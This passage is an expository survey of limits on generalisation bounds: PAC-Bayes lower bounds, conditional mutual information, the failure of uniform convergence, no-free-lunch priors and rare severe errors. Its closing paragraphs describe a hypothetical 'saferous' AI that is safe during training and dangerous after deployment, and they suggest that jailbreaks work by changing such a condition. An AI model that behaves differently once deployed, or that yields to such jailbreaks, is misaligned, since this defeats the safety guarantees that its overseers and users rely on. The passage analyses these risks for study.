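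A learner that draws at random from all the thresholds that fit has an average divergence of only 6.5 nats from a uniform prior on this source. It does worse if the numbers that occur are powers of two, because more than half of the thresholds that fit then lie between the smallest positive example and half its value. The draw therefore usually reveals that example's position. As N grows, the divergence from any prior grows without limit, but only as fast as ln ln N.

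Livni and Moran (2020), in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, proved that every learner has this problem. For any learner that takes n examples and any number B, there is a source, labelled without error by some threshold, on which, with probability at least 1/16, either the divergence exceeds B or the risk exceeds 25%. This holds for every prior, even one chosen with full knowledge of the source. Because the labels contain no errors, the result also covers the forms that are tighter at low error, such as Seeger's and Catoni's.

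The proof has to fix the learner before choosing the source. If we knew how the inputs were distributed, we could pick about 1/ε thresholds that divide the probability evenly and use a uniform prior on them. The complexity term would then be about ln(1/ε) for any N. No single source is hard for every learner, so the proof has to construct a hard source for each learner.

The construction uses Ramsey theory, a branch of mathematics about finding regular patterns inside large structures. If N is large enough, then for samples from some large subset of the numbers, the learner's predictions depend almost entirely on the order of the examples and their labels rather than on the numerical values. The hard source draws uniformly from this subset and has its true threshold in the middle.

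A successful learner must give small numbers a low probability of being positive and large numbers a high one. This probability depends only on a number's order relative to the training examples, so it can change only at those examples and must jump by roughly 1/n or more at one of them. If we move that example without changing the order, the jump moves with it, so we can locate the example from the posterior. No single prior can be close to the posteriors for all of the huge number of possible positions, so the divergence must grow with the number of positions.

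The dependence on N is extremely weak. Livni and Moran show that the number of examples needed for a useful PAC-Bayes bound grows at least as fast as log\* N, the number of times one must take the logarithm of N to get below 1. For N = 2⁶⁴, log\* N is 4, and the constants in the theorem make its lower bound trivial for numbers of that size. Livni and Moran call this weak dependence perhaps the biggest caveat. They leave open whether some learner could achieve a small bound with about log\* N examples, and suggest borrowing from privacy-preserving algorithms, which can learn thresholds from about (log\* N)² examples.

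The theorem is therefore compatible with the useful bounds researchers have computed for neural networks. But it shows that PAC-Bayes cannot fully account for what can be learned, because thresholds are learnable and no PAC-Bayes argument can prove this for every data distribution.

### Counting only the examples in play

The mutual information between the training set and the learned hypothesis has a similar problem. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020) explain in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* that a single example from a continuous source contains infinite information. A learner that reveals one example therefore has infinite mutual information, even though it has not overfitted much.

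One way to keep the information finite is to draw 2n examples in n pairs and toss a coin for each pair to decide which example goes into the training set. The conditional mutual information (CMI) measures how much information the learned hypothesis contains about the coin tosses when all 2n examples are already known. Each toss has at most one bit of information, so the CMI is at most n ln 2 nats. For a loss between 0 and 1, the average gap between the risk and the training error is at most √(2·CMI/n). If the training error is always zero, the average risk is at most 3·CMI/n.

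This works for thresholds because, once we know the 2n numbers, a learner that puts its threshold at the largest negative training example has at most 2n + 1 possible outputs. For n = 1,000, its CMI is at most ln 2,001, or 7.6 nats, and its average risk is at most 2.3%, even if the inputs are real numbers. The bound again depends on the logarithm of a class size, but the class now contains only the predictors that the learner could produce from these 2,000 examples.

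More generally, Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that every class of VC dimension d has a learner that minimises training error with a CMI of at most d ln n + 2. Not every learner that minimises training error meets this bound, because many thresholds fit the same data equally well and a learner could pick one whose later digits encode the whole training set. The result also gives no useful guarantee for a class that can fit arbitrary labels on n objects, as large networks evidently can, because d ln n then exceeds the trivial limit of n ln 2.

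The conditional mutual information (CMI) guarantee is limited to an average over training sets. Suppose a learner memorises its data with probability p and otherwise returns a fixed hypothesis. Its CMI is about pn bits, so a low CMI can't rule out failures with probability below about CMI/n. In the threshold example, this probability is about 1%, whereas a PAC-Bayes bound can reduce its failure probability to one in a million with a few extra nats. The CMI also depends on what the learner would have done with other training sets. Steinke and Zakynthinou note that Fredrik Hellström and Giuseppe Durisi have since extended the method to PAC-Bayes and single-draw bounds.

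Conditioning doesn't solve every case. *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (2022) studies gradient descent on convex losses, which have no misleading local minima. It constructs problems where both ordinary and conditional PAC-Bayes bounds fail if we add Gaussian noise to the final weights, the usual way to compute such bounds for networks. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues also describe a problem where most bounds based on KL divergence fail but uniform stability succeeds.

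### A good predictor that fails on a typical sample

Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiment had ruled out useful bounds for a whole architecture. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, showed that a uniform bound can be vacuous even when it covers only the predictors that training produces on the given source, all of which have low risk.

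Their simplest example is a linear classifier. A few coordinates of each input carry a signal that determines the label, and a very large number D of other coordinates contain Gaussian noise. Training starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step per example, which adds the input, multiplied by its label of 1 or −1, to the weights. The weights therefore contain both the signal and the sum of the noise in the training examples. The table gives the classifier's scores for inputs whose correct label is positive.

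| Input | Signal | Noise | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| New example | 4 | near 0 | about 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

New examples have unrelated noise, so the classifier is nearly always right about them. If D is 1,000 times the number of training examples, the classifier makes about one mistake in 25,000. But if we reverse the signs of the noise coordinates in the training set, it gets every training example wrong. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed training set is just as likely as the original one.

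A uniform bound may exclude a small fraction δ of unlucky samples, but it must exclude the same samples for every predictor. Nearly every sample is the reversal of another, so some remaining sample still produces a predictor whose risk is near zero but whose error on another remaining sample is 100%. The bound must therefore be close to 1.

Nagarajan and Kolter argue that PAC-Bayes bounds fail here too, and the Seeger–Maurer form shows why. It holds for all posteriors at once, so the posterior learned from one sample must usually satisfy it on the reversed sample as well. Suppose the randomised predictor has a risk of ε but, like the original classifier, is wrong on the whole reversed sample. The divergence between the two error rates is then kl(1, ε) = ln(1/ε), so the complexity term on the right-hand side of the bound must be at least that large. For a risk of one mistake in 25,000, this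 is at least ten nats per example for any prior. On the training set, where the same posterior has zero error, the bound can then limit the risk only to 1 − ε or more.

A different posterior can avoid the problem. Setting the noise weights to zero leaves an accurate classifier with so few parameters that ordinary bounds are small. But those bounds apply to the modified classifier and don't explain why the original generalises. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that the successful bounds for compressed or randomised networks may work the same way, by suppressing what the network picked up from the noise.

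Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, point out that the argument depends on predictors whose training error is much higher than their risk. A safety guarantee only has to rule out risk much higher than training error, and no such example can exist for one-sided bounds, which rule out only that case. In the linear example, every predictor considered has a risk below ε, so its risk can't exceed its training error by more than ε. But this reasoning assumes the low risk, so it can't explain it. Nagarajan and Kolter say that making the existing proof techniques purely one-sided is not straightforward. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that one-sided uniform bounds fail for a high-dimensional regression problem, as earlier work had conjectured.

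Real training produces similar effects. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. Test error fell as they increased the training set from about 4,000 to 65,000 examples. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, which gives an equally typical dataset, the network misclassified every moved point.

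They also trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits, one image at a time. The distance between the starting weights and the trained weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4. If a PAC-Bayes bound uses Gaussians of fixed width and centres the prior on the starting weights, its divergence term grows with the square of this distance, so it would grow as n^0.8. The square-root bound would then shrink only as n^(−0.1), so ten times as much data would lower it by about a fifth. The actual test error shrank as n^(−0.43), which is a reduction of nearly two thirds for the same increase in data.

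One response is to let the set of hypotheses depend on the sample. *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets* (Dupuis, Viallard and colleagues, 2024) applies PAC-Bayes to random sets of hypotheses, such as all the weights that one run of noisy gradient descent passes through. The bound covers every point at which the run might have stopped, but it still includes a term for how far the distribution over such sets is from a prior.

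### No bound is tight for every source

Ebtekar and colleagues consider it unclear whether bounds of this kind can explain practical networks. The negative results they list include *Fantastic Generalization Measures Are Nowhere to Be Found*, a 2024 paper by Michael Gastpar and colleagues. They also list positive indications, including several of the computed bounds for networks, such as Dziugaite and Roy's.

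A bound can't be tight in all cases if the class can fit any labels. To see why, suppose fair coin tosses determine the labels of a very large set of objects. A guessing learner picks at random among all the labellings that fit the training set, so it mislabels about half of the new objects. A lucky learner happens to have the true labelling built in and always returns it, so its risk is zero.

The guesser and the lucky learner both return a random labelling that fits the training data, so nobody can tell them apart from the training set and the returned predictor alone. A bound computed only from these must therefore be about 50% or more for both learners, because the guesser's error is about 50%. The lucky learner's error is about zero, so the bound is at least about 50 percentage points too high for it.

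A PAC-Bayes bound can be tight for a learner that happens to choose the true labelling, if the prior strongly favours that labelling. But the prior's total mass is 1, so it must give very little to nearly all the other labellings, and the bound will be loose if one of those is true instead.

### Where the prior comes from

The no-free-lunch theorems show the same for learning. In the version that Ebtekar and colleagues use, a function assigns one of k labels to each object, and the learner has seen the labels of some of the objects. For any unseen object and any label, exactly 1/k of the functions that fit the data assign that label to that object. Unless the learner prefers some functions to others, the data give no reason to predict one label over another.

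In their example, a function maps whole numbers from 0 to 18 to numbers in the same range, with arithmetic modulo 19. The learner sees that it maps 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. The function x fits these observations, but so does x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), which maps 0 to 9. Most people would prefer x.

The size of the class doesn't justify that preference. The first function belongs to the class of straight lines a₁x + a₀, and the second to the class x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Each class has 361 members and so a log-cardinality of 5.9 nats, which means the finite-class theorem gives both the same limit on the generalisation gap. A small gap is useful only if the class contains a function that fits, and the theorem doesn't show which class does.

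PAC-Bayes bounds have the same symmetry, because applying any one-to-one relabelling of the hypotheses to both the prior and the posterior leaves the KL divergence unchanged. The bound is therefore not automatically tighter for functions that people find simple, and the prior mass on accurate predictors that Picard-Weibel and colleagues found necessary has to come from outside the bound.

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that experience with earlier problems can't be the ultimate source of good priors, because learning which priors work is another learning problem, and the same counting applies to it. They illustrate this with a population of creatures, each with genes that encode one function from the example above. Each day, only the creatures that answer that day's question correctly survive. If the initial population contains all functions in equal numbers, the survivors of the first three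 days have only a 1 in 19 chance of surviving the fourth. Evolution can therefore produce good priors only by exploiting a bias already present in the initial population.

The no-free-lunch theorems don't invalidate a bound computed for a particular network. They imply only that nobody can guarantee such a result for every possible source.

### A preference for short programs

Ebtekar and colleagues propose a bias towards short programs, as in Solomonoff's prior, but they measure length relative to the information already available. Their ideal predictor averages the predictions of all programs, giving more weight to shorter ones. The programs can look things up in a fixed store of existing knowledge, such as a snapshot of the World Wide Web. A program that uses a published model can then be very short, because it only has to include the model's location.

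Their main theorem compares this predictor with any rival, measuring loss as the total negative logarithm of the probabilities each gave to the data. Up to a constant, the rival's advantage is at most the information about the data that its code contains and the store does not. If that is 20 bits, the rival gains at most about 20 bits in total, however long the data. A second theorem shows that no short program can reliably generate such information, even with access to random numbers. In the arithmetic example, we can easily write a program that settles on the function x after one observation, but one that settles on the cubic function as early would need the other two observations built in.

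The guarantee is therefore that no available method will do much better, and Ebtekar and colleagues accept that the ideal predictor may still be inaccurate. They list several other difficulties:

- Simplicity depends on the programming language, and even Solomonoff's prior can take almost any form on sequences of a given length. They reply that the store of knowledge includes every language we have, so the choice of a starting language costs little.
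- Nobody can compute the ideal predictor. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable predictor does badly against some computable rival.
- The theorem covers only the logarithmic loss. If we count mistakes instead, some sequence makes the ideal predictor wrong every time, while always guessing 0 or always guessing 1 is right at least half the time. They doubt that such sequences arise naturally.

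They also name Simon McGregor, Daniel Herrmann, Sven Neth and Tom Sterkenburg as critics of the view that Solomonoff's method is the gold standard for learning from data.

Whether real networks have a bias of this kind is an empirical question. Ebtekar and colleagues cite the narrow-teacher theorem as a step toward answering it, because small networks can encode small circuits. They leave open whether the bias extends to all short programs and what it means for practical training methods.

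### What a 1% bound can hide

Even a tight bound limits only the average error. Suppose a predictor makes 83 mistakes on 10,000 test examples. At 95% confidence, the sharpest test-set bound limits its error rate to 1.0%. Suppose also that one kind of input makes up 0.1% of cases, and that the predictor gets every one of them badly wrong. About ten of the 83 mistakes will be of this kind, but the bound would be the same if all 83 were scattered at random. If the predictor handles a million cases a day, it will make 1,000 of these severe errors.

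A smaller sample may miss the fault. A random set of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of containing no affected inputs.

A loss function that weights severe errors more heavily can help. If severe errors score 1 and ordinary mistakes score 0.001, the fault adds 0.001 to the average loss, so a bound below 0.001 would rule it out. Getting such a bound takes about 3,000 test examples if the sample contains no severe errors and the loss from ordinary mistakes is negligible. A bound computed on the training data takes many more. The 80-bit adaptor for a safety judge, which had a total complexity of about 70 nats, would need about 70,000 examples.

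If we know which kind of input to worry about, we can test it directly. Testing about 300 such inputs without finding a mistake limits the error rate on that kind of input to 1%, at 95% confidence. If only one input in 1,000 is of that kind, finding 300 by random sampling would take about 300,000 examples, so someone would have to collect them deliberately, and the bound doesn't show which kind to collect.

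A rare fault can also matter more if the source of the data changes. If the affected inputs grow from 0.1% to 10% of cases, the fault alone produces an error rate of 10%. If the correct labels stay the same and no input becomes more than C times as common, the risk grows by a factor of at most C, so the old bound multiplied by C holds for the new source. A 1% bound becomes 10% for C = 10 and 100%, which is vacuous, for C = 100. No finite C works if the new source includes inputs that never occurred in the old one.

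Ebtekar and colleagues mention image classifiers that tell water birds from land birds partly by whether the background contains water. Such a classifier can have a low error rate and a valid bound as long as most water birds appear in front of water.

Ebtekar and colleagues also give an example from AI safety, adapted from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Given any condition that holds throughout training but not after deployment, they define "saferous" to mean safe while the condition holds and dangerous otherwise. Every safe response in the training data is also saferous, so the data support both descriptions equally well. A system that learned to be saferous would have the same training error, and the same bound, as one that learned to be safe. They suggest that most jailbreaks, prompts that get around a language model's safety training, work by changing such a condition.
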